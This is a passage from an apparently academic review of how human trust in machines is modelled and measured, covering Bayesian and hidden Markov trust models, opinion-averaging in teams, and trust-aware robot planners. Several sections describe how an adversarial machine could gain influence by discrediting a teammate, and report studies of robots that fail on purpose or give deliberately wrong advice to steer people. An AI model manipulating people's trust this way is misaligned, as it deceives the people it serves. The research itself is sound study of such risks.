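The data came from 39 people in the drone experiment by Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues. Participants steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. An automatic detector, which was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, indicated whether a threat was present. Each person completed 100 trials and rated their trust after every one. The Beta model had a root-mean-square error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo.

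The design of the comparison favours the Beta model in two ways. Guo and Yang restricted the other two models to the machine's performance history, leaving out the interventions that OPTIMo was designed to use. They also tested the models on the dataset in which Yang and colleagues had seen trust settle, where a model that has settling built in should do well. It is not yet known how well the Beta model does with other tasks.

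### When the order of events matters

The Beta model keeps only two totals, so the order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust. Chen's trust ends at 0.64 whether the two failures come before or after the eight successes. This doesn't fit ordinary experience well, because the machine seems to have improved if the failures came first and to have broken if they came last.

One remedy is to let old evidence fade. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) describes a model of trust between peers in a network that multiplies the previous level of trust by a forgetting factor, such as 0.85, at each step. Applying the same factor to Chen's counts, so that all earlier successes and failures shrink by 15 per cent before each new event, gives very different results:

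| History | Mean trust, plain counts | Mean trust, fading counts |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures, then eight successes | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Eight successes, then two failures | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Eighty successes | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Eighty successes, then one failure | 0.96 | 0.69 |

Plain and fading counts differ most when a reliable machine suddenly starts failing. After 80 successes, it takes 41 failures in a row to bring Chen's mean trust below 0.5 with plain counts, but only three with fading counts. Linear models also predict a quick reaction. In the formula that Fan and colleagues used for their simulated attacks, one failure after a long run of successes lowers trust from nearly 1 to 0.8, however long the run was.

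Two findings suggest that recent events affect trust more than earlier ones. Lee's operators reacted to faults over several trials, so the effect of a fault depended on how long ago it had happened. In the evacuation trials with the staged fire, only an error during the emergency stopped people from following the robot. Neither finding isolates the effect of order, because the situation changed along with the timing. A direct test would show two groups the same successes and failures in different orders and compare their trust at the end.

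If recent events do count for more, plain counts will overstate how long people go on trusting a machine that has changed. But with a fading factor of 0.85, the total evidence never exceeds the equivalent of about seven events, so Chen's trust would keep jumping up and down. Slower fading would be a compromise. People may instead discount the past only when they suspect that something has changed. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's reliability stays constant, which they list as one of their model's limits. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* drops this assumption and studies agents whose performance and behaviour change at different speeds.

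The original Beta model updates trust after a task ends, based on whether the task succeeded or failed. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) presents a refinement that updates trust during the task from a continuous score, which suits a robot that a person watches while it works.

### Predicting choices instead of ratings

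An evaluator often has no trust ratings at all, only a log of the advice that people accepted and rejected. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, use such logs to fit an input-output hidden Markov model. It is hidden because nobody observes the person's state of trust, and "input-output" means that known facts about the situation influence both the state and the choice that follows from it. The model consists of three sets of probabilities:

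- **Initial:** P(z₁ | x₁, o), the chance of starting in each state of trust
- **Transition:** P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, xₜ, eₜ₋₁), the chance of moving from one state to another
- **Emission:** P(accept | zₜ, xₜ, eₜ₋₁), the chance of accepting the advice in a given state

Here z is the state of trust, x describes the task and what is at stake, o is the person's background, and e records whether the previous advice was right and whether the person accepted it.

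Suppose the states are low, medium and high trust, and Chen would accept the advice with probability 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. An evaluator puts the chances of these states at 20, 50 and 30 per cent, which gives a 63 per cent chance that she will accept. She rejects the advice. Rejection is most likely in the low state, so by Bayes' rule the chances of the three states become 38, 54 and 8 per cent.

Then she learns that the advice was right. Suppose that after such an outcome the transition probabilities are these:

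| From | To low | To medium | To high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| High | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The chances for the next container are then 32, 48 and 20 per cent, and the chance that she accepts is 56 per cent. Her rejection lowered the estimate of her trust, and the news that she had been wrong raised it part of the way back. To simplify this step, Li and colleagues predict from the most likely sequence of states instead of averaging over all of them.

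Li and colleagues tested the model on 245 people recruited online, who were given seven facts about a person and judged whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 20 such judgements with advice from a program that was right on 15 of them, and learned the correct answer after each one. Participants gained 10 points for a right decision and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group. Li and colleagues tried models with two to six states and chose the three-state model using a criterion that penalises complexity.

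They divided the participants into five groups, fitted the model to four, predicted the choices of the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested the model on every group. They scored predictions for individuals with macro-F1, which gives acceptances and rejections equal importance even when one is much more common. The hidden Markov model scored higher than every alternative, including general-purpose learning programs and a model in which people weigh costs and benefits, though the paper shows the scores only in a chart. The cost-benefit model discounted the adviser's older results, but it differed from the hidden Markov model in so many other ways that its lower score is only weak evidence about whether people discount older results.

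Li and colleagues also removed parts of their model to see which ones mattered. Predictions worsened most when they removed the previous task's feedback from either the transitions or the emissions. The latest outcome thus seems to affect choices both directly and by changing the state of trust. People in the group with higher penalties were about two to four percentage points more likely to stay in the same state.

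Contrary to the usual pattern, people in the low state were 23 percentage points less likely to move up to the medium state after accepting right advice than after accepting wrong advice. It is more likely that the hidden states don't correspond exactly to trust than that right advice keeps trust from rising. Li and colleagues fitted the states to choices alone, then labelled them low, medium and high by how often people in each state accepted advice. Because the last outcome also influences acceptance directly, the model can represent some of the effect of good advice through that direct influence, without a change of state. The model may still predict choices well, but an evaluator who wants to read its states as trust should check them against ratings. *When To Seek Help* (2024) makes this kind of check, comparing trust estimated from behaviour alone with what people report.

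### Fitting a model to a new person

A new analyst has no history, so an evaluator has to start from what earlier people did. The Beta model has four numbers to estimate: the starting values of a and b and the two weights. Guo and Yang first estimate them for every earlier participant, which shows which values are common and which are rare. For a new person they choose the set of values θ that maximises

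Σ log Beta(tᵢ; aᵢ, bᵢ) + log P(θ)

The sum measures how well θ explains the person's ratings tᵢ, and P(θ) is how common such values were among earlier participants. This method is called maximum a posteriori estimation. After two or three ratings, the estimate of θ stays close to the typical person's values, and with more ratings it moves towards the values that best fit the individual. Predicted trust changes with every success and failure between ratings, but θ can change only when the person gives a new rating.

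An example shows why the model needs ratings from earlier people. Suppose Dina rates her trust at 0.90 after eight successes and at 0.60 after the first failure. Setting both starting values to 1 and the weights to 1 and 5 fits both ratings exactly. Setting both starting values to 10 and the weights to 10 and 50 fits them too, because multiplying all four numbers by ten doesn't change the mean. But the predicted spread of her ratings around the mean does change. After the eight successes, her ratings would typically differ from the mean by 0.09 in the first version and by 0.03 in the second. Dina's two ratings aren't enough to tell which version is right, but the ratings of 38 earlier people give a good idea of how much people's ratings usually vary.

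The main test started from ten ratings in a row, followed by one every ten trials. Guo and Yang then varied each number in turn:

| Ratings at the start | RMSE | | Trials between later ratings | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.076 | | 2 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.072 | | 5 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 0.071 | | 10 | 0.072 |
| 40 | 0.068 | | 25 | 0.085 |

Extra ratings at the start helped little, but regular ratings later on helped more. An evaluator in the customs hall would therefore do better to ask for five or ten ratings on the first morning, and then one every few containers, than to run a long trial period.

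### Testing a model on people it has not seen

How an evaluator divides the data affects what a test can show. Holding out randomly chosen ratings is the weakest method, because trust carries over from one rating to the next and a model can predict a missing rating from its neighbours. Xu tested OPTIMo on later sessions with the same people, which shows whether a model stays accurate for someone after it has been fitted to their earlier data. Li and colleagues tested their model on people whose data they hadn't used to fit it. Guo and Yang's method falls between these two. They left out one person at a time when estimating which parameter values were common, but then gave the model that person's first ten ratings and every tenth one afterwards.

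The errors from these tests are not directly comparable, because trust is easy to predict in a task where it hardly changes. A very simple baseline, such as repeating the person's last rating, helps show how much a model adds. Guo and Yang report no such baseline. Most of their participants' trust levelled off, and the model received a new rating every ten trials, so the simple rule's error might have been close to 0.072.

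A model of trust can be less accurate for people whose data were not used to fit it. In an earlier experiment, Xu fitted a linear model of changes in trust to 80 per cent of the data and tested it on participants he had set aside. The root-mean-square error was 0.13 on the data used for fitting and 0.19 on the new participants. On a scale from −1 to 1, an error of 0.19 means that 95 per cent of predictions should fall within 0.37 of the true change. Many changes in trust are smaller than that, and Xu himself describes the model's predictive power as only moderate.

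In the same experiment, personal factors such as expertise and attitudes explained more of the change in trust than the robot's behaviour did. This surprised Xu, and it conflicts with a review summarised in *When To Seek Help*, which ranks a person's characteristics below the robot's performance and the environment as influences on trust. Both findings could be true if a better robot raises most people's trust, but by very different amounts.

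Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants into three types. Most were what they call Bayesian decision makers, whose trust followed the drones' performance and settled. Oscillators' trust kept rising and falling. Disbelievers hardly trusted the drones, and four participants gave very low ratings almost throughout. The types depend partly on the method, because one of the two measures used for sorting was how badly the Beta model predicted each person's trust. "Oscillator" may therefore cover several kinds of people whom the model doesn't fit, including some who reacted to things it leaves out, such as workload or the type of error.

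An average across such types can be wrong for everyone. If half of a team trusts a machine at 0.8 and the other half at zero, a model of the average person predicts 0.4. Separate models for each person do badly when there are few ratings, as Lee and Moray's equation did on Xu's data. The usual compromise is to start with a model of the group and adjust it to the individual, but this works only if the group included people like the new person. If an evaluator had fitted the Beta model only to believers, the model would need many ratings from a disbeliever before its predictions fell far enough.

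For the same reason, a low average error can hide large errors for some people. The Beta model's RMSE averaged 0.072 across participants, with a standard deviation of 0.053, so its predictions were much worse for some people than for others. Anyone who plans to act on a trust model, whether to support a team or to mislead it, needs to know its error for each person.

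## Modelling how team members appraise one another

People in a team learn about a machine from each other as well as from its record. If Boris tells Chen that the adviser caught a difficult shipment last week, her trust in it may rise even though she didn't see it happen. And if Chen gives more weight to the machine, she gives less to Boris, Amara or her own judgement. A model of one person and one machine leaves out both effects. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) notes that there is very little research on trust in teams with several people and several robots.

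### Averaging opinions

Suppose the analysts and the adviser each estimate the chance that a container holds contraband. Amara says 20 per cent, Boris 30, Chen 40 and the adviser 80. An influence matrix lists the weight that each member gives to every member's answer, including their own:

| | Amara | Boris | Chen | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Boris | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
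| Chen | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Adviser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row sums to one, so the weights are relative, and a team of experts can have the same matrix as a team of beginners. The adviser gives the analysts no weight because it reads only the X-ray image.

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described how a group could reach a consensus by repeated averaging. If xⱼ(k) is member j's opinion after k rounds of discussion, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives to member j, then

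xᵢ(k + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · xⱼ(k)

After one round, all three analysts say 35 per cent. Their average has risen from 30 to 35, which cuts the gap to the machine's 80 by a tenth, from 50 points to 45. The gap shrinks by another tenth in every later round, because each new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the machine's figure. After ten rounds, about 35 per cent of the original gap remains (0.9¹⁰), and the analysts say 63 per cent.

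If they went on long enough, they would end up at 80 per cent. Under this rule, the others always end up agreeing with a member who never changes their mind, unless someone else is equally stubborn. The weight they give that member affects only how long this takes. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, about 90 per cent of the gap would remain after ten rounds. The machine can have this effect without being hostile or even wrong. A stubborn colleague limits its influence. If Boris stays at 30 per cent whatever the others say, Amara and Chen settle at 42.5 per cent, much closer to him because they give him three times the machine's weight.

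The matrix also shows how a machine can gain influence without improving its own record. If Amara stops listening to Boris and divides his 0.3 among the others in proportion to their existing weights, the adviser's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.14. An adversarial machine could cause this shift by discrediting Boris.

### Holding on to a first opinion

People rarely give up their first opinion as completely as DeGroot's rule requires. The sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an attachment to it:

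xᵢ(k + 1) = λ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · xⱼ(k) + (1 − λ) · xᵢ(0)

Here λ is the weight on the discussion and 1 − λ the weight on the opinion the person started with. Let h be the analysts' average, h₀ its starting value and m the machine's view. With λ at one half, discussion stops changing the average when

h = 0.5 · (0.9h + 0.1m) + 0.5 · h₀

which gives h = (10h₀ + m) ÷ 11. The final shift is one eleventh of the gap, or about 9 per cent, however long the discussion lasts. The analysts' average goes from 30 to 34.5, and they still disagree, at 29.5, 34.5 and 39.5.

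If people put just 10 per cent of the weight on their first opinion, the final shift falls from the whole gap to 47 per cent of it. Forecasting how far a machine can shift a team's opinions therefore requires good estimates of both λ and the influence matrix.

The formula also comes in more than one version. *Predictive models for human–AI nexus in group decision making* (Askarisichani, Bullo and colleagues, 2022) gives one in which the attachment equals the weight that people give themselves, rather than being a separate number. For analysts with a self-weight of 0.3, this version predicts a final shift of 19 per cent. The review describes Friedkin and Johnsen's model as the only one whose predictions of opinion change have been confirmed by a sustained series of experiments with people. Friedkin co-wrote the review and took part in many of those experiments.

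### How a team learns who knows what

Both models take the weights as given. One explanation for them is transactive memory, a term the psychologist Daniel Wegner used in 1987 for a team's shared knowledge of who knows what. If Amara is the expert on mixed loads and Chen on shipping documents, Boris doesn't have to master either subject, as long as he knows whom to ask. Studies cited in the 2022 review found that teams with more developed transactive memory performed better.

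Mei, Friedkin and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into equations in *Dynamic Models of Appraisal Networks Explaining Collective Learning*. In their model, a team divides each task into shares, and each member performs better the smaller their share is relative to their skill. The best division gives everyone a share in proportion to their skill, but at first nobody knows how skilled the others are. Each member i holds an appraisal aᵢⱼ of every member j's relative skill, and each person's appraisals sum to one. To divide the work, everyone starts with an equal share, and each member i repeatedly passes a fraction aᵢⱼ of what they hold to each member j until the shares stop changing.

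Each member then observes dᵢ, the difference between their own performance and that of some part of the team. Their appraisals change at these rates:

Appraisal of oneself: aᵢᵢ · (1 − aᵢᵢ) · dᵢ

Appraisal of colleague j: −aᵢᵢ · aᵢⱼ · dᵢ

Suppose Amara's appraisals are 0.4 for herself, 0.4 for Boris and 0.2 for Chen, and her performance exceeds the performance she observes by 0.5. Her appraisal of herself rises at a rate of 0.12, while her appraisals of Boris and Chen fall at rates of 0.08 and 0.04. Under these equations, she will always rate Boris twice as highly as Chen, even if Boris does badly and Chen does well, because she learns only how she compares with the others as a group.

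Mei and colleagues prove that a team's division of work approaches the best one if information about each member's performance reaches every other member, directly or through a chain of observers. The members may still disagree about who is good at what. If they also discuss their appraisals and average them by DeGroot's rule, they all come to appraise each other correctly, even if information about only one member's performance reaches everyone. This second proof depends on a conjecture that appraisals never fall to zero, which Mei and colleagues checked by simulation.

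In simulated teams of six, learning could fail when members observed too little of each other's work or held on to their first appraisals. A different problem arises if the customs adviser never revises its appraisals and gives all its weight to itself. It then never passes work on, so the procedure for dividing the work ends with the machine doing everything. The proofs exclude such a member by requiring that work can flow from any member to any other. They also assume fixed skills, a single kind of skill and feedback without errors, so they show what a team could learn under good conditions. Experiments would need to test whether real teams learn this way.

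### Measuring influence with 100 chips

In *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks*, Askarisichani, Huang and colleagues (2020) gave 31 teams of four people the same 45 trivia questions. Members first answered alone, then saw each other's answers, discussed them by text chat and agreed on one answer. They could also consult one of four AI agents, but doing so lowered their score. The correct answer appeared immediately after the team answered. After every five questions, each person divided 100 chips among the four members, including themselves, to show how much each had influenced their answers, and these divisions formed an influence matrix for that round.

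By the last round, all four members named the same person as most influential in about 74 per cent of teams. In one team, the members answered 49, 70, 36 and 58 per cent of the questions correctly, and the chips went mainly to the member who scored 70. Across all teams, however, the correlation between a person's accuracy and the chips they received from others was only 0.35, so accuracy accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in chips received. Less accurate people also spread their chips more evenly, perhaps because they found it harder to tell who was good.

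People who gave themselves more chips received more from others, with a correlation of 0.22. Part of this correlation arises because people who keep more chips have fewer to give away. If Boris keeps 70 chips and everyone else divides theirs equally, he gives each colleague only ten, so they receive less from others than he does, although nobody favours him. The relationship remained significant when Askarisichani and colleagues used a measure that leaves out the chips people keep, so more confident people seem to have more influence. It is harder to tell from nine rounds whether confidence leads to influence or results from it.

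They then tried to predict each round's matrix from the previous one. Their main rule builds in all three patterns:

Mᵢⱼ(t + 1) = 0.6 · Mᵢⱼ(t) + 0.4 · [ yᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − yᵢ) ÷ 4 ]

M is the influence matrix, and y is each person's share of right answers multiplied by their self-weight, scaled so that the four values sum to one. Skilled, confident members attract weight, and members with a low y give nearly equal weight to everyone. The mean squared errors on data set aside for testing were as follows:

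| Method of prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.0110 |
| No change since the last round | 0.0073 |
| Rule adapted from Mei and colleagues | 0.0073 |
| Linear model, previous weights only | 0.0061 |
| Linear model, previous weights and accuracy | 0.0059 |
| Rule based on accuracy and confidence | 0.0058 |
| Neural network, previous weights and accuracy | 0.0058 |

The rule adapted from Mei and colleagues did no better than assuming that nothing changes. The best methods reduced the squared error by about a fifth, but most of that improvement was possible without knowing who had answered correctly. The rule based on accuracy and confidence may have done well largely because it pulls weights towards equality. In the team described above, if all four members had equal self-weights, the bracketed term would predict that the best member gives herself only 28 of her 100 chips and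 receives 26 from the weakest member. The close fit is therefore limited evidence that people track accuracy in the way the rule describes.

Chat messages also helped predict influence. A neural network given only the first round's weights and everyone's accuracy had an error of 0.0079 in later rounds. Adding the timing, tone and content of messages lowered the error to 0.0069, slightly better than assuming no change since the latest survey. An auditor or an adversarial teammate could therefore use software that reads a team's chat to track its members' influence after surveying them only once.

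According to the 2022 review, teams in related experiments judged their human members accurately but their AI agents poorly, and relied too much on an agent once they had decided to consult it. The difference in accuracy may be due more to how much chance members had to learn about the agents than to the agents being machines. Members saw each other's answers to every question but saw an agent's answer only when they asked for it, and according to the review they explored the agents too little.

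### Hearing about a machine from a teammate

When people can't watch a machine themselves, they may depend on a colleague's opinion of it. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the Beta model, which counts a machine's successes and failures, to include such second-hand experience. Suppose Boris tells Chen how much he trusts the adviser. If his trust is higher than hers, her positive evidence a grows by

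g · (Chen's trust in Boris) · (Boris's trust in the adviser − Chen's trust in the adviser)

where g is a personal weight for good reports. If his trust is lower, her negative evidence b grows in the same way, with a separate weight for bad reports.

With a = 9 and b = 5, as before, Chen's mean trust in the adviser is 0.64. Boris reports 0.95, and g is 10. Her trust in the adviser rises to 0.70 if she trusts Boris at 0.8, but only to 0.66 if she trusts him at 0.2. A report that matches her own view changes neither that view nor how firmly she holds it. If Boris repeats his 0.95, the formula raises her trust each time, as if he had new evidence. The model also assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully, so it doesn't cover false reports, the case of most interest to an attacker.

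Guo, Yang and Shi tested the model on 15 pairs of people who searched images for threats in 15 sessions. In each session, one person was randomly assigned a drone that was right 90 per cent of the time, and the other a drone that was right 60 per cent of the time. Afterwards, each person rated their own drone, exchanged ratings with their partner, and then rated their partner's drone and their partner.

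The full model's root-mean-square error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. Without second-hand experience, the errors were 0.085 and 0.107. These errors were measured on the same ratings used to fit the model, and the full model has six parameters per person and drone, while the simpler version has four. The simpler version also can't change a person's trust in a drone during sessions when the teammate is using it, so any such change adds to its error. The results still suggest that people's ratings respond to what a teammate reports, at least when an experimenter asks for a new rating straight after the report.

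### Learning where a machine fails

A single weight can't show whether people know which kinds of load they should overrule the adviser on. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the division between the cases a machine gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary, and a person's idea of that division a mental model. They studied what makes the boundary easy to learn.

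Online workers inspected objects on a simulated production line with advice from a machine called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting made money on average only when Marvin was right more than 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16. Workers could not judge the objects on their own, so their score depended on learning when Marvin failed. Each version of the task had 25 workers.

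On average, people came closer to the best possible score as they gained experience, but they often learned the pattern of errors one part at a time. For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later worked out that colour didn't matter. Scores were higher when a single pair of features, such as "red and square", described all the errors than when it took two such pairs. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased. Bansal and colleagues also report that people learned better when a rule cleanly separated errors from correct answers than when Marvin failed on only some of the cases the rule described.

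Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove careless workers. This probably also removed some people who had tried but failed to learn, so the results may make the task look easier than it was. Customs analysts would also get less feedback than the participants did.

If the findings carry over to customs work, a machine that fails on all mixed loads would be easier to work with than an equally accurate one whose errors follow a complicated rule. An attacker who can choose where the machine fails would prefer the complicated rule, because analysts would struggle to learn which answers to reject. There is little other evidence, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes research comparing patterns of AI errors as scarce.

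### How quickly people reappraise a colleague

An attacker who wants to discredit Boris needs to know how quickly his colleagues revise their opinion of him, and so does a designer who wants them to notice when he improves. In the trivia teams, influence weights changed little from the fourth round onwards. People may have formed accurate views after about 20 questions, or they may have been slow to change views they already held. The survey also made stable weights more likely, because it asked about influence on all past questions. By the ninth round, the latest five questions made up only a ninth of what people were asked to judge.

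These models don't establish how quickly people revise their appraisals of human teammates. The rule that Askarisichani and colleagues fitted moves weights 40 per cent of the way to their new target each round, but each round consisted of five questions with immediate answers, and the experiment didn't change anyone's ability during the session. Mei and colleagues prove where appraisals end up but leave the speed of learning as an adjustable number. Guo, Yang and Shi collected ratings of trust between human teammates but reported the model's fit only for trust in the drones.

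A direct test would change one member's performance halfway through, for example by secretly giving that person the right answers in the first half only. After each round, the others would divide their chips based only on the last five questions. Repeating the test with a machine teammate, whose answers are shown as often as the person's, would reveal whether people revise their opinions of colleagues and machines at different speeds.

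## Choosing machine behaviour with a trust model

A helpful machine can use a trust model to choose actions by their effect on the task and on people's trust, which determines how much help people will accept later. Researchers usually model this choice as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which trust is the hidden part of the state and the machine's actions change it. The reward depends only on the team's performance, so the planner raises trust only when that should improve performance.

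### A robot that clears a table

Min Chen, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues built such a planner in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. A robot arm clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or steps in and picks up the object. The team's reward depends on the object and the outcome:

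| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other parts of the POMDP are as follows:

- **State:** the objects still on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which it can't
- **Action:** the object the robot reaches for next
- **Observation:** whether the person steps in
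- **Transition:** the object leaves the table and trust changes
- **Discount:** each reward counts 1 per cent less than it would have one step earlier

Trust changes according to a linear Gaussian equation:

θ(t + 1) ~ Normal(αₑ · θ(t) + βₑ, σₑ)

Here θ is trust and e is the outcome for a particular object. The new level of trust is random, with a spread of σₑ around a mean that depends linearly on the old level. Suppose α = 0.8 and β = 1.4 after a success, and α = 0.7 and β = 0.3 after a failure. A success then raises trust from 4 to 4.6 or from 6 to 6.2, while a failure lowers it from 4 to 3.1 or from 6 to 4.5. In the equations that Chen and colleagues fitted, successes also helped most when trust was low, and failures hurt most when it was high.

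Two more formulas link trust to the person's choice about object j:

q = S(γⱼ · θ + ηⱼ)

P(person lets the robot continue) = S(q · r_success + (1 − q) · r_failure)

Here q is the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success, the rewards r come from the table, γⱼ and ηⱼ are fitted numbers, and S(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If q rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the chance that the person lets the robot take the glass rises from 35 to 86 per cent. For a bottle, it rises only from 67 to 71 per cent, because dropping a bottle carries no penalty. A capable robot that people don't yet trust should therefore start with the bottles.

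The robot keeps a probability b for each of the seven trust levels. When it reaches for object j, sees the person's response h and observes the outcome e, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ′) ∝ Σ P(θ′ | θ, e) · P(h | θ, j) · b(θ)

The sum runs over the old trust levels θ, and the robot then scales the results so that they add up to one. A planning algorithm finds the best next action for each set of remaining objects and each set of probabilities.

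Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people online, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in and answered Muir's questions about trust after each object. A model in which choices depended on trust fitted only slightly better than one in which they didn't, with log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4. The model with trust had at least three more parameters, so the fit alone is weak evidence that trust affects people's choices.

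Chen and colleagues' experiments give better evidence. They compared the planner with a robot that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. The planner started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Neither robot ever failed. Among 201 online participants, teams with the planner earned significantly more, because people stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. Another 20 people worked with a real robot arm. With the planner, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71 per cent less often for the glass than they did with the robot that ignored trust.

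Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the planner's advantage seems to have come from reaching for the glass when trust was already high. Chen and colleagues also found that the same success raised trust more when it came early. They interpret this as a primacy effect, a tendency to give early evidence more weight, but it could also be because trust that is already high has less room to rise. The comparison also doesn't show that a robot needs a trust model, since a simple rule to leave fragile objects until last might have worked just as well.

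### When more trust makes the team worse

The robot in these experiments could do everything it attempted, so any trust it gained was deserved. Chen and colleagues then considered a robot that drops the glass nine times in ten. The expected reward is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 if the person leaves the glass to this robot and 0 if the person steps in, so the team does better when the person trusts the robot less.

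At first, Chen and colleagues gave the robot no way to lower trust on purpose. It reached for the glass straight away, while the person was most likely to step in. They then allowed the robot to fail on purpose with any object, and cut the reward for clearing a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The robot now reached for the can first, to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person stepped in, their trust was probably already low enough for them to step in at the glass too. If the person let it continue, the robot failed on purpose with the bottles before reaching for the glass, so that the person would be more likely to take over.

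The lower reward for bottles makes this worthwhile. Failing with all three bottles loses the team at most 0.9 in reward, so the team gains overall if the failures make the person more than about 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot (0.9 ÷ 7.8). At the original reward, the team would lose up to 3, and that likelihood would have to fall by more than about 38 points.

A planner that maximised trust instead also started with the glass, because a failure reduces trust less when trust is low, and then chose actions to build trust. Over 10,000 simulated runs, its average reward was −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the planner that maximised performance. The difference is statistically significant because there were so many runs, but it is small. The reported test statistic implies that it is about 6 per cent of the standard deviation between runs.

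Chen and colleagues used the fitted model to calculate how the robot that fails on purpose would behave, and they simulated the person's responses. They did not test this robot with real people. The model also has only one level of trust for the whole robot, so when the robot drops a bottle, the simulated person automatically trusts it less with the glass, whereas a real person might conclude only that it is bad at handling bottles.

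### Showing more or less information

A machine can also influence how much people rely on it by changing what it shows them. Some researchers alter explanations, or use warnings and forced reflection, which later sections cover. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) varied transparency (the amount of information on the screen) according to estimates of a person's trust and workload.

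In each mission, participants searched 15 simulated buildings, half of which on average held gunmen. A robot scouted each building and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching in heavy armour took 7 seconds and was always safe. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, but meeting gunmen added 20 seconds. At low transparency, the robot reported only whether it had detected gunmen and which armour to wear. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger, and high transparency also added seven thermal images.

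The robot was right only 70 per cent of the time, so overtrust would waste time. By these figures, someone who followed every recommendation would take an average of 8 seconds per building, while someone who ignored the robot and always wore heavy armour would take 7. People could benefit from the robot only by recognising some of its errors, which the images allowed them to do.

Akash and colleagues fitted a model to data from 196 people who had worked with all three levels. The model classed trust and workload as either low or high, inferring trust from whether people followed the advice and workload from how long they took to respond. It predicted that people would reject the advice 99.7 per cent of the time when trust was low and accept it 97.9 per cent of the time when trust was high. "Trust" in this model is therefore almost the same as the person's latest choice, and the model can't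 represent someone who complies while doubting the robot.

The planner chose the level of transparency by this reward:

R = ζ · R_decision + (1 − ζ) · R_response

R_decision penalises time lost through the choice of armour, R_response penalises slow responses, and ζ sets their relative importance. With ζ at 0.50, the planner mostly chose medium transparency and never chose high. With ζ at 0.91 and 0.95, it showed the images when it estimated that trust was very probably high, which gave the person a chance to notice errors.

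Two experiments with 100 and 97 people compared these policies with fixed levels of transparency. Fixed high transparency produced the best decisions and the slowest responses. All three adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. The policy with ζ at 0.91 produced better but slower decisions than fixed medium transparency. A designer can use ζ to trade accuracy against speed, but the results don't show that adapting to each person helps. Researchers could test this by comparing an adaptive policy with one that shows the same mix of levels in random order.

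### A robot that gains from bad advice

A planner's behaviour depends heavily on what it assumes people do when they distrust a machine. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) compares two models of a person who doesn't follow a robot's advice. In the disuse model, the person decides alone, while in the reverse psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

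They simulated a similar search of 15 sites, in which a robot advises a person whether to wear protective gear. Weighting injury and time as they did gives these costs per site:

| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Trust follows the Beta model, and its mean is the probability that the person follows the advice. Suppose trust is 0.2, the person does the opposite of any advice they don't follow, and the robot is sure that a site is safe. If the robot truthfully recommends going without gear, the person wears it anyway with probability 0.8, and the expected cost is 41.2. If it recommends the gear, the person goes without it with probability 0.8, and the expected cost is 14.8, so the bad advice is more likely to lead to the better decision.

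It also makes later decisions easier to control. The person sees that the site was safe, counts the recommendation as a failure and trusts the robot less, which makes them even more likely to do the opposite of what it recommends. The robot can steer this person well when trust is very high or very low, and has least control when trust is near one half. In these simulations a failure counted twice as much as a success, so when trust was near one half, the planner could gain control faster by lowering trust than by raising it. The disuse model did not create this incentive, because a person who ignores the robot can't be steered by bad advice.

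To discourage the behaviour, Guo and colleagues added a bonus whenever the recommendation matched what was really at the site. The bonus fell from about 30 points at the first site to almost nothing at the last, so the robot had a reason to build trust early but could concentrate on the task later. These were the results for an accurate robot that assumed reverse psychology and started with trust at 0.33:

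| Robot's reward | What the person really does | Team score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | The opposite | −768 | 0.22 |
| Task only | Decides alone | −809 | 0.22 |
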